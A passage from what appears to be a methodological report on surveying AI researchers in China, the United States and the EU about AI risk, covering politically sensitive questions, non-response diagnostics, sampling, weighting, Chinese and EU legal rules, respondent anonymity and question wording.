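Other officials emphasise different dangers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's risks that did not mention extinction. His top concern was social stability, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). A Chinese respondent looking for the standard answer could therefore justify a high or a low probability. The scientists who speak openly are also eminent, and doctoral students may doubt that they have the same freedom.

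In the United States, the government's preference was clear that month. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissing the idea that AI will destroy the world, which he compared to warnings about climate change. His administration had cut funding for climate research the year before, so an AI researcher with a federal grant could reasonably read the comparison as a threat. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the debate in "starkly personal terms". The survey Sandle reported suggests that colleagues push the other way. It is hard to say which pressure is stronger, and both may be weak for most tenured professors.

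European researchers face less obvious pressure on this question. Euronews's *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump's dismissal with worry in Europe and China. Leaders' worry could in principle lead researchers to overstate their own, but it is hard to see who would punish a European academic for a low estimate.

Within companies, the preferred answer depends on the employer. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Chinese news report about three Anthropic researchers who had warned publicly that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. They were still working there, so a worried answer is unlikely to do an Anthropic researcher much harm, and sceptics there may feel more pressure than worriers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports a similar warning from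 a Google DeepMind researcher who had already left. That could mean that current staff there feel less free to speak, or only that alarmed people tend to leave.

Even when promised anonymity, someone who spends every working day making AI more capable may not want to admit to themselves that the work could be catastrophic. This would lower the figures in all four columns, probably most for researchers at companies.

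**Trust in government.** The theory's prediction is firmest for this row. A Chinese researcher who says the government cannot regulate AI well is criticising the state, and all four conditions could easily hold. Chinese scientists' public warnings about AI fit this pattern, because they often come with praise for official policy. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that superintelligence could lead to catastrophe and then commends China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Interviews like this suggest that researchers can safely call AI dangerous, but they provide no evidence that researchers can safely call the government careless about it.

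American academics often criticise the federal government, and many of their colleagues would expect them to. Researchers on temporary visas have reasons to sound less critical. These pressures could cancel out or leave a bias in either direction. In the European Union, the first problem is that "the government" is ambiguous, since respondents might think of the European Commission or of any of 27 national governments.

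In China, the bias in answers about military AI probably depends on whose army the question is about. Chinese officials call for restraint. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes China's UN ambassador urging countries in 2023 to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", and President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A respondent who expresses worry about military AI in general is therefore repeating the official line, and some may do so without much conviction. Objecting to the Chinese army's own use of AI is far riskier. A survey that asks only about "military AI" could find Chinese researchers more worried than Americans because general worry matches the official line.

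At American companies, which questions are sensitive depends partly on the employer's business. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An employee who opposes that work may hesitate to say so in writing.

**Surveillance.** Most Chinese respondents will probably understate their worries about surveillance by their own government. Worry about data theft by criminals or foreigners is much safer to admit, and it ranked second in Chen's essay, so a question about "AI and privacy" would be less sensitive than one about state surveillance. Asking about surveillance also reminds respondents that someone may be watching, which strengthens the second condition. The question should therefore come late in the questionnaire, where it can affect few other answers.

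In America and Europe this worry is respectable among academics, and European law bans some uses of AI for surveillance. The question is sensitive there mainly for people with family in China, because the harm in the fourth condition can fall on their relatives.

**Slowing development.** The sensitivity of this question can change within weeks. In February 2026 Zeng said in the *China Daily* interview that it was "better to slow down a bit" for safety. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that proposed pacing frontier development and called for continued American limits on chip sales to China. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) attributes the "Cold War" accusation to a *Global Times* editorial about this essay. The foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's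 *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Chinese expert calls Amodei's claims about China "hostile" and "groundless".

Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with measures against China, so these attacks do not show that officials dislike every kind of slowdown. *Qiushi* discussed threats to human survival two months later without calling for slower development. A careful team would therefore avoid words like "pace" and "frontier", ask about all countries slowing together, and record the date of each reply.

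American researchers also get conflicting signals. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". By 20 November, after meeting Xi, he was talking about "joint guardrails". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed Amodei's essay, and their support adds to the pressure on junior staff at all three companies to favour a slowdown.

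Questions about an employer's safety record hardly apply to most academics, because universities seldom deploy powerful AI systems. But Chinese universities are under Party leadership, so criticising one may feel slightly political.

The question about respondents' own employer is probably the most sensitive of the six for company staff, partly because of their contracts. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. Few companies publish their current terms, so a team should ask pilot respondents what they have signed. Even an ordinary confidentiality clause can stop an employee from saying whether the company skipped a safety test, so a skipped question may reflect a legal duty rather than fear. Asking for a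 general opinion, such as how far respondents trust large AI companies to put safety first, avoids most of this problem but doesn't measure their views of their own employer.

### Asking pilot respondents what each referent wants to hear

The table is a set of educated guesses, and Blair and colleagues advise testing such guesses by asking respondents about their second-order beliefs, meaning what they think other people think. A pilot of a few dozen researchers in each country can do this cheaply. After each draft question, the team asks four more, one for each condition:

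- Who, if anyone, might a researcher at an institution like yours think of when answering this?
- Could that person or organisation find out how the researcher answered?
- Which answer would they prefer?
- What might happen to a researcher who gave a different one?

The four follow-up questions are about "a researcher" so that pilot respondents don't have to admit anything about themselves. Each respondent should be randomly assigned either the draft question or the follow-ups, since thinking about who might be watching could change their own answer. Different respondents may also name different referents for the same question. Blair and colleagues found that participants in the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, varied widely in who they thought was sponsoring it.

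The team has to count how many people meet all the conditions. Suppose that in one country 60% of pilot respondents think the government could learn their answer, 70% think it prefers a particular answer, and 50% expect negative consequences for giving a different one. The share who believe all three could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so the team has to keep each person's answers together to find it. Because the pilot is small, the estimate will also be imprecise. If 12 of 40 people meet all the conditions, the estimate is 30% with a standard error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a very sensitive question from a harmless one, but not to rank questions with similar estimates.

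The method has a weakness in China, because asking what the government wants to hear is itself sensitive. Pilot respondents may say that it has no preference. Asking which answer would surprise colleagues, or which one a university's press office would not want published, is less sensitive and still informative. Chinese researchers who have moved abroad can speak more freely, but their knowledge may be out of date. Someone who left in 2024 would not have experienced the mood there after Amodei's essay.

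### Comparing skipped questions

The second diagnostic uses data the team will collect anyway. People often skip a question or say "don't know" when they find it risky, but they also do so when they find it hard. A high rate of item non-response therefore suggests sensitivity only if it exceeds the rate on neutral questions of similar difficulty.

Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen, then a doctoral student, used this idea to compare countries. They took the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and calculated for each national sample

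self-censorship index = average non-response on sensitive questions − average non-response on neutral questions

The three sensitive questions covered confidence in the government, democracy and respect for human rights. The three neutral ones covered trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. Subtracting the rate for the neutral questions removes the general habit of saying "don't know", which differs between countries for reasons unrelated to fear.

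The index averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. The difference was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from a few countries. Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. China scored among the highest in its three most recent samples (2001, 2007 and 2012). Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Countries that elected their ruler, even in flawed elections, scored 2 to 4 points lower than other authoritarian countries. Scores were not reliably higher in countries with more repressive governments.

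Shen and Truex argue that frightened people would refuse sensitive questions more often, so the low scores cast doubt on the idea that citizens of most dictatorships are hiding their hatred of the government. This inference may be wrong, because the index measures only skipped questions, and frightened people can also lie. If respondents think that skipping a question about the Party looks suspicious, they will give the safe answer, and the index will stay low. Truex accepts that surveys almost certainly overstate support for the Party, and studies using indirect questions in China have sometimes found much more misreporting than the skipped questions suggest.

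The study has other limits. Shen and Truex chose their neutral questions partly arbitrarily, although they got similar results with two questions and with twenty. The harshest dictatorships do not allow the World Values Survey in, and the Chinese data are more than a decade old.

It is unclear how far the results apply to AI researchers. In China the index was higher among women, older people, the less educated, rural residents and people outside the Party. Respondents born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skipped sensitive questions about as often as people in Western democracies do. Chinese AI researchers are typically young and highly educated, so going by these results, they would skip few sensitive questions. But researchers have careers to lose, and unlike most people in those samples, they are named on the invitation list.

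In a survey of AI researchers, the neutral questions have to be as hard to answer as the sensitive ones. A question about the probability of extinction could be matched with one about the probability that AI will reach some technical milestone by 2035, which is about as difficult to estimate but not sensitive. Comparing the extinction question with one about job satisfaction would mostly measure how hard forecasting is. The team should also randomise the order of the questions, so that later ones do not look sensitive just because tired respondents stop early.

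Suppose 300 researchers in China and 300 in the European Union are asked whether they trust their government. In China 14% skip the question and 4% skip a matched neutral one, while in the EU the figures are 6% and 4%. The index, which is the difference between the two skip rates, is 10 points in China and 2 in the EU. The standard error of the 8-point gap is at most 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If 70% of the researchers in China who answered expressed trust, and the extra 10% who skipped the question all lack it, the true share who trust their government is about 63%.

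That correction covers only the people who skipped the question. If few people skip a question but the pilot respondents said it was about the state and expected a penalty, the team should still treat the question as sensitive and ask it indirectly.

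## Choosing, reaching and protecting respondents in each country

A good indirect question is of little use if the team asks different kinds of people in different countries, or if the invitation frightens them. Before running a survey, the team has to decide whom to invite, check whether the law allows it to question them, and make sure that nobody can trace an answer to the person who gave it.

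### Where the names come from

Authors at leading conferences are the easiest sampling frame, because the proceedings are public and many papers print email addresses. The choice of leading conferences seems to matter little, since Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 ESPAI respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample. But everyone in that comparison publishes in English at an elite venue, so it is no guide to the views of a lecturer in Lanzhou who publishes in Chinese, or an engineer in San Francisco whose employer keeps the work secret.

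A conference frame can also yield too few respondents in some countries. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) analysed the migration questions from the 2019 survey that Baobao Zhang's team ran. Of the 452 respondents with a known country of residence, 209 lived in the United States and 21 in China. An estimate of 50% from 21 people has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the survey could detect only a very large difference between the two groups. Chinese institutions now supply far more of the papers at these conferences, so a new survey would reach more researchers in China.

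Sampling from the preprint server arXiv reaches a wider range of researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues chose it over a database of journal articles because researchers in companies and the public sector also post there. It still leaves out anyone whose employer forbids posting.

Sampling from Chinese-language journals would add researchers at provincial universities and state institutes who seldom publish in English. The main Chinese index, CNKI, cut off some foreign access in 2023, so a partner in China would probably have to compile the list. Adding these researchers would also make the Chinese and American samples less comparable, since America has no equivalent group. The team should record which list each person came from, compare only conference authors across countries, and report the Chinese-language group separately.

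No public list covers company staff who do not publish, but a team can piece one together from patents, professional networking sites and the contributor lists in some companies' model reports. This works better in some countries than others. LinkedIn closed its mainland Chinese service in 2023, so searching it will turn up American engineers more easily than Chinese ones. Asking respondents to pass the invitation on reaches more staff, but friends often think alike and nobody knows how likely any one person was to receive it, so the team needs to report these replies separately.

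| Sampling frame | Whom it misses in China | Whom it misses in the US | Whom it misses in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading conferences | Authors who publish in Chinese, military researchers | Staff at secretive companies | Applied researchers who publish in engineering or medical journals |
| arXiv | Authors who publish only in Chinese journals | Staff whose employers forbid posting | Industrial engineers who do not write papers |
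| Chinese-language venues | Researchers who publish only in English | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| Company staff lists | Academics, and staff with profiles only on Chinese sites | Academics, and staff with no public profile | Academics, and staff of small firms |

Many researchers will be on several lists, so the team should merge the lists before drawing a sample. If it invites 20% of the conference list and 10% of the arXiv list separately, somebody on both has a 28% chance of an invitation (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), and people on both lists will be overrepresented. Merging by name alone causes errors, particularly in China, where thousands of researchers may share a Latin spelling such as "Wei Wang". Matching by email address and past affiliations is safer.

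### Which country a researcher belongs to

A survey that compares countries should classify researchers by where they work now, so a researcher in China is someone who currently works there, wherever they studied. The survey can ask, "In which country or region do you do most of your work?" The words "or region" let respondents choose Hong Kong or Taiwan without the survey team having to take a position on their status.

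Nationality and place of training belong in separate questions, because both help to show which other governments a respondent may have in mind. Among Zwetsloot and colleagues' respondents with a first degree from China, 53% saw more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years. A Tsinghua graduate in Toronto who expects to go home may answer a question about Chinese surveillance as cautiously as a colleague in Beijing. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use the country of a first degree as a stand-in for citizenship, but this misclassifies anyone who went abroad for that degree.

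Recording all three also helps separate the influence of the workplace from that of upbringing. If researchers trained in China but working in America answer like their American colleagues and unlike researchers in China, the workplace is a likelier explanation for the difference than upbringing. This would not be proof, because people who emigrate may already have differed from those who stayed.

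Some respondents will not name a country. In the UCL survey, 495 of the 4,260 people in the final dataset (12%) did not. The team can attach a country code to each invitation, based on the author's latest affiliation, and use it when the answer is missing. Affiliations go out of date, so the respondent's own answer should take priority.

### Weighting for who replied

Industry researchers tend to reply less often than academics. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely to work in universities than 446 people who had not replied, and that their respondents' publications were cited less. ESPAI had a similar shortfall, the size of which may differ between countries.

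Suppose the team invites 2,000 people in each of two countries, 1,200 from universities and 800 from industry. In both countries, 50% of the university researchers and 30% of the industry researchers favour a slowdown, so true support is 42%. In country A, 15% of each group reply and the survey finds 42%. In country B, 15% of university researchers also reply, but only 5% of industry researchers do.

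| Country B | Invited | Replied | Favour a slowdown | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 1,200 | 180 | 50% | 0.73 |
| Industry | 800 | 40 | 30% | 2.20 |

The raw result in country B is 102 supporters out of 220, or 46%, which is four points too high. To correct it, the team gives each person a weight:

weight = group's share of those invited ÷ group's share of those who replied

Industry researchers were 40% of those invited but 18% of those who replied, so each industry reply gets a weight of about 2.2. The correct weighted figure is 0.6 × 50% (other researchers) + 0.4 × 30% (industry researchers) = 42%.

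The correction reduces precision because the result now depends heavily on 40 people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 167, so the 220 replies give about as much precision as 167 unweighted ones.

Weighting can also make an estimate worse. Suppose that worried staff in country B were the most likely to delete the invitation, so that only 15% of the 40 who replied favour a slowdown, compared with 30% of all 800. The unweighted figure is then 44%, which happens to be close to the true figure of 42%. The weighted figure is 36%, because weighting has more than doubled the influence of an unrepresentative group. Weighting also cannot correct for false answers, people missing from the sampling frame, or a group from which nobody replied.

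A better check is to go back to about 100 randomly chosen people who did not reply, offer them more money and ask only two or three questions. If their answers match those of the first respondents, the weighted figures deserve more trust. The team should do this in every country, since a check in America does not show whether the replies from China are representative.

### Chinese rules on foreign-run surveys

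ESPAI and the UCL team emailed authors around the world, with approval from ethics committees at Bonn and UCL. As written, Chinese law requires more than ethics approval from a foreign team that wants to survey people in China. Article 52 of the *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, requires a foreign body to "authorize an institution qualified for foreign-related statistical survey". Each social survey, a category that would include a questionnaire about AI risk, also needs its own approval.

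The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) sets out the approval procedure. Foreign bodies may not "directly conduct any market or social investigation in China". The rules cover any survey that a foreign body commissions, funds or helps to run, and any survey whose data or results go to one. A professor in Shanghai who runs a survey alone therefore needs approval if the results go to a co-author in Oxford. Hong Kong universities probably count as foreign, because the rules treat any body outside the mainland's customs territory as foreign.

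The measures are old but still in use. 重庆市统计局's *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范* (2025), a set of licensing rules for the city of Chongqing, cited them as a legal basis in June 2025. The measures do not mention online surveys, so a team would need a Chinese lawyer's advice on whether emailing a questionnaire from London counts as conducting a survey inside China.

For a university team, the practical consequences are considerable:

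- **The partner.** Only a licensed institution can apply. To get a licence it must have run at least three surveys, or earned 300,000 yuan from them, in the previous year. Most computer science departments would not qualify, so the team will need a survey centre or a commercial firm.
- **The timetable.** The partner submits the contract, the survey plan and the full questionnaire. The bureau has 20 working days to decide and can take ten more. Every later change needs a new application with the same time limit. A pilot in China is itself a survey, so early drafts are easier to test on Chinese researchers abroad.
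- **The experiments.** Every randomised version of a question should go into the application, including the lists for indirect questions.
- **The invitation.** The survey institution has to explain the purpose and may not mislead respondents or use another body's name. ESPAI's vague description, "the future of AI progress", might be too thin. "The future of AI, including its benefits and risks" would be accurate without sounding alarmed.

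The bureau may not approve every question. The measures prohibit surveys that could harm the national interest or social stability. Officials said at the time that the aim was to protect state secrets and stability, according to CECC's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a note by a US congressional commission on China. A question about trust in the government's handling of AI could easily be rejected on these grounds. If the bureau removes a question, the team should report that it has no Chinese figure rather than substitute a milder question, which would not be comparable.

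Under Article 54 of the State Council's regulations, the fine for an illegal survey can reach 2 million yuan even if the survey made no money. The Chinese partner, who cannot leave the jurisdiction as easily, faces most of the risk.

American rules now also limit the choice of partner. The Pentagon told 30 universities this summer to review their foreign collaborations or risk their eligibility for federal research money, according to 胡 (2026), in *正听丨不应给科研合作贴上“安全标签”*, a critical commentary in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. The review focused on the "1286 list" of 130 foreign institutions, 88 of them Chinese. In October the Pentagon reported that the universities had ended all cooperation with listed institutions, which China's commerce ministry condemned in 央广网's *商务部就美国防部公布所谓科研安全审查结果事答记者问* (2026). An American team should check a Chinese partner against the list before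 signing anything. Inviting individual researchers at a listed university differs from signing a contract with the university, but paying them from a federal grant could still cause trouble.

### Data protection in China and the European Union

Even with approval to run a survey, researchers may face legal limits on what they do with the answers. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to organisations in China and, under Article 3, to some foreign ones that analyse the behaviour of people there. Article 39 requires "separate consent" before anyone sends personal information abroad, so respondents must agree specifically to the transfer as well as to taking part. Researchers must also tell them who the foreign recipient is and what it will do with the data.

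Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law gives extra protection to sensitive information. Its examples include religious belief, health and financial accounts, but not political opinion. However, the definition covers anything whose leak could easily endanger a person's dignity or safety, so a cautious team would treat criticism of the government as sensitive. Rules from March 2024 exempt small exports of ordinary personal information from the contract or certification that the law otherwise requires, but this exemption doesn't cover sensitive information, even about a few hundred people.

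The simplest solution is for the Chinese partner to anonymise the answers before they leave the country, since properly anonymised data is not personal information under the law. This solves the export problem, but the survey rules still apply because the results are going to a foreign body.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any team based in the EU, wherever its respondents live, and some teams elsewhere. Under Article 9, organisations need a special justification to process data on "political opinions", and for a survey this is usually explicit consent. A view on whether governments should slow AI down could well count as a political opinion.

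Under the GDPR, a file without names is still personal data if somebody could realistically work out whose row is whose. Recital 26 defines identifiability by "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". A team should also avoid sending raw European answers to China, because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate. Each partner can instead keep its own raw data and share an anonymous file. The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, so a team should check the text in force when it starts.

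Article 11 of the GDPR helps teams that want to hold less information about their respondents, because they do not have to keep identifying details just to answer later requests for access or deletion. If a team can't link responses to individuals, the consent form should warn people that they can't withdraw after submitting.

### Russia's "undesirable" organisations

Including Russia in a survey exposes respondents to a danger that consent forms cannot remove. Since 2015 Russian prosecutors have been able to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable" if they consider it a threat to the constitutional order, defence or security of the state. The list includes Bard College and Yale University. Taking part in a listed organisation's activities is an offence, and doing so repeatedly can be a crime. Since 2021 the ban has also applied to Russian citizens abroad.

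The law does not clearly define participation, and Russian courts have fined people for sharing an organisation's material, so answering a questionnaire might count. A team should check every university, funder and partner against the justice ministry's register, and check again on the day the invitations go out. If any of them is listed, the team should not invite people in Russia. Leaving the name off the invitation would hide the risk from respondents without reducing it.

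### Testing the sponsor's name and the promise of confidentiality

Whether people reply to a survey, and sometimes what they say, depends partly on who is asking. Robert Groves and colleagues (2012) mailed a survey to Americans whose past support for the March of Dimes, a health charity, was already known. Some letters named the charity as the sponsor and others named the University of Michigan. The university version drew more replies, and the charity's supporters were over-represented among those who answered the charity version. ESPAI's 2022 test of logos found no consistent effect on response rates, but it did not measure how researchers in China react to a foreign sponsor.

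An invitation from a foreign institution that offers researchers money for views on their own field might look alarming. 国家安全部's *落入间谍陷阱的他，“自救”成功* (2026), a warning from China's Ministry of State Security, describes a Chinese researcher abroad who accepted paid consulting work for an investment firm. The questions began as ordinary academic ones and moved on to secret projects, and the ministry identified the clients as spies. It did not prosecute him, because he had broken off contact and reported the matter. The case did not involve a survey, but it began in a similar way. The invitation should promise that no question concerns the respondent's own projects, funding or data, and the questionnaire should keep to that.

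Promises of confidentiality can also backfire. In experiments by Eleanor Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz (1992), people who received a more elaborate promise expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. Singer and colleagues (1995) later reviewed experiments on such promises and found that they raised response rates when the subject was sensitive and made little difference otherwise. Neither finding comes from an authoritarian state.

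A team can test both effects on its own respondents. To test the effect of the sponsor, it needs two institutions that are actually running the survey, such as a Chinese university and a European one. Half the invitations, chosen at random, open with the Chinese university's name, and the rest open with the European university's name. The consent page names both universities to everyone, because inventing or hiding a sponsor would be unethical and, in China, illegal.

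The confidentiality test should come after people have agreed to take part. Everyone receives the full legal information. A random half then see one sentence repeating that answers are confidential, while the rest see a short paragraph explaining how the team separates answers from names. Because the wording can't affect who agreed to take part, a difference in answers must come from the wording or chance, provided that few people quit at that point. A difference between the two sponsor groups is harder to interpret, because the sponsor's name may have changed who replied as well as what they said.

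These experiments are much better at detecting changes in who replies than changes in answers. If the team invites 3,000 people in a country and 10% reply, the standard error of the difference in reply rates between the two invitations is 1.1 points. But each invitation yields only 150 respondents, so the standard error of a difference in their answers is 5.8 points. The team can therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Finding no difference would be weak evidence that respondents feel safe, also because frightened people might ignore the invitation whichever wording they receive.

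China's survey rules require the front page to show the survey institution's licence number, the approving authority and the approval number, and the sponsor test cannot remove this cue. Respondents therefore learn that officials have read the questions, and some may infer that officials will read the answers. The team can make the pages look alike by adding a similar box with an ethics approval number to the American and European versions, but approval from a university committee does not mean the same thing.

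A survey team must be able to keep any promise of confidentiality it makes. Boston College's oral history project promised confidentiality to former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, but American courts later ordered the college to hand some of the interviews to the British authorities. If the team never stores a link between names and answers, no court can make the team hand it over.

### Anonymity in a small profession

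A dataset without names can still identify people when the profession is small. The table follows one row of an imaginary file that gives each respondent's country, subfield, career stage and employer. The numbers are made up but plausible.

| What the row reveals | Researchers in the sampling frame who fit |
|---|---|
| Works in China | 6,000 |
| and specialises in robot learning | 300 |
| and is a full professor | 60 |
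| and works at one particular university | 2 |

Two people fit the description, and each can recognise the other's answers by elimination. Adding gender or year of doctorate would probably narrow it to one person. Anyone with a web browser can look up such details, and AI agents can now do it for every row of the dataset at little cost.

Respondents are easier to identify in published data when readers know who took part. Grace and colleagues published the anonymised ESPAI answers, and their paper thanks many participants by name, with their consent. The list does not include their answers, but readers can be almost certain that each person named is in the file, so detailed background columns would be riskier there than in a survey that kept participation secret. A team working in China should not publish such a list.

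The first remedy is to use coarse categories. The team can replace employers' names with three types (university, company, government), keep two career stages and four subfields, and omit everything else. That leaves 24 combinations per country, with an average of about 12 people in each if there are 300 respondents. The team can then merge the small ones until each has at least five. Statisticians call a file *k*-anonymous if every combination in it covers at least *k* people.

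This protection fails if everyone in a combination gives the same answer. When all six senior company researchers in a country say they distrust the government, anyone who knows that someone is among the six learns that person's view. Published tables carry the same risk. The State Council's regulations count "tabulated data that makes it possible to infer the identities" of individuals as identifying information in its own right. Teams should merge or withhold a cell whenever the share of respondents giving a sensitive answer is close to 0% or 100%.

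Written comments need more care than numerical answers. O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers to their open question about what worries researchers most, and quoted some verbatim. Colleagues may recognise someone who mentions a particular project or uses a favourite phrase, and Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer an author's location and occupation from online comments. For sensitive countries, a team should publish only the categories it sorted the comments into.

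The team must also protect the data it holds before publication. Survey platforms often log internet addresses and locations by default, so someone has to switch this off before invitations go out. Personal links stop people from answering twice, but they tie each answer to an email address. A safer link carries a random single-use code and a label for the invitee's group, such as "China, industry". Weighting needs only the group. One team member keeps the list of names and codes and destroys it when the survey closes. Another holds the answers without the codes. Reminders go to everyone invited because nobody knows who has replied.

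Payment can undo these protections, as the student survey that collected WeChat IDs showed. After the last question, respondents should go to a separate form that asks only where to send the money. If both forms record the time, someone can match them by the minute, so the payment form should store no times and the team should pay in weekly batches. The payment records will still show who took part. ESPAI sent most of its rewards through an outside company, and any company used this way learns the recipients' contact details. Respondents in every country should be able to decline the money or give it to charity, and a university's auditors should agree in advance on the minimum payment records they need to see.

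The last remedy is to control who gets the data and when. A team can publish the coarse file at once and deposit the detailed one with a data archive, which gives access to vetted researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Delaying the detailed release by a few years also helps, because people change jobs and a question may become less politically sensitive. Restricted access makes it harder for outsiders to find errors; critics can check ESPAI's results partly because its file is open. The archive can reduce this problem by running other researchers' code on the detailed file and returning only the results that pass a disclosure check.

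## Writing and translating questions so that they mean the same thing

Once a team can reach comparable researchers in each country, it has to ask them all the same question, which is hard even in one language. In the 2023 ESPAI, which was all in English, the format of a question about AI's arrival affected researchers' answers more than the region where they had studied did.

### How far wording moves the answers

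ESPAI used two randomly assigned question formats to ask when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Half the respondents estimated how many years would pass before the probability of its arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure points on the same curve, but the average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second. This difference was larger than the 11-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and everyone else.

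Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight, so format is unlikely to explain their regional gap. But it could distort a comparison between surveys that used different formats. If one survey used fixed probabilities in Beijing and another used fixed dates in Boston, the Chinese researchers could appear to expect the machines 17 years sooner even if both groups held the same views.

A second ESPAI result shows an even larger gap. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at "every task" by 2047, but gave the same chance to the automation of all occupations only by 2116. The two sets of questions differed in more than the one word that critics sometimes blame for the gap. Only the "tasks" version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the "occupations" question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons,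 shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suspect, from trying out the questions on people, that some respondents thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or took automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines. A translator would have to reproduce the instructions and the order of questions as well as the words "tasks" and "occupations".

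Some wording changes make no difference. ESPAI tried two definitions of AI safety research, one of which added work on biased models as an example, and the answers were statistically indistinguishable. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question left the median at 5%. Nobody can reliably tell which edits are harmless by reading them, so the team has to test them.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks in 2022, also asked college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, the team showed people from the same sample the odds of various events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about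 750,000 times lower. By comparison, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the tournament, gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for forecasters with a strong track record.

The follow-up changed both the odds format and the list of rare events, so it is unclear which one mattered. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' quantitative training might shrink the effect, which is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large would hide the difference between 5% in one region and 10% in another. A team should use one format everywhere, with the same examples or none, and give a random part of the sample the other format to measure its effect.

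Improving a borrowed question also makes its results hard to compare with the original's. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put ESPAI's extinction question to people attending a talk at Harvard on the dangers of AI. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" and replaced the blank answer box with seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". The median before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% in ESPAI. Most of that gap surely comes from who attends such a talk, but Kestin and Soares list both changes among the possible causes, and their data cannot separate the effects.

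Respondents also make mistakes. In ESPAI, 196 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible when the question is whether something will have happened by then, and others typed a year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues cleaned up these answers afterwards. An online form can flag such errors as people make them, if the warning appears in every language.

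### When the report gets the question wrong

Even when respondents understand a question, the survey team may misreport their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented forecasts from a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

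Two panellists can both answer 33% for each scenario and mean different things. One has no idea which scenario will happen but expects everyone to agree about it afterwards, and so gives rapid progress a one-in-three chance. The other is certain that AI will land somewhere between the scenarios and that the panel will split three ways, and so is sure that rapid progress won't clearly happen. The expected share of the panel choosing a scenario equals the probability of that scenario only if the panel will be unanimous.

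Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, compared the error to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of victory. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the use of probabilities and offered only to add that the scenario was the "best matching" one. By 2 December, less than three weeks after the first criticism, the institute had reworded both texts to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The exchange also revealed a problem with the slow scenario. Bouchard thought it described so much progress that it would pull estimates upwards, while Murphy reported that some panellists thought it had already come true.

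The institute asked people to forecast others' answers because such forecasts can be scored and rewarded. But a question about what others will say about what has happened is easy to misread, and translation can cause further misreadings. As an easy safeguard, researchers can write the sentence that will report each result before they begin the survey, and then ask pilot respondents whether it describes what they meant.

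### Translating as a team

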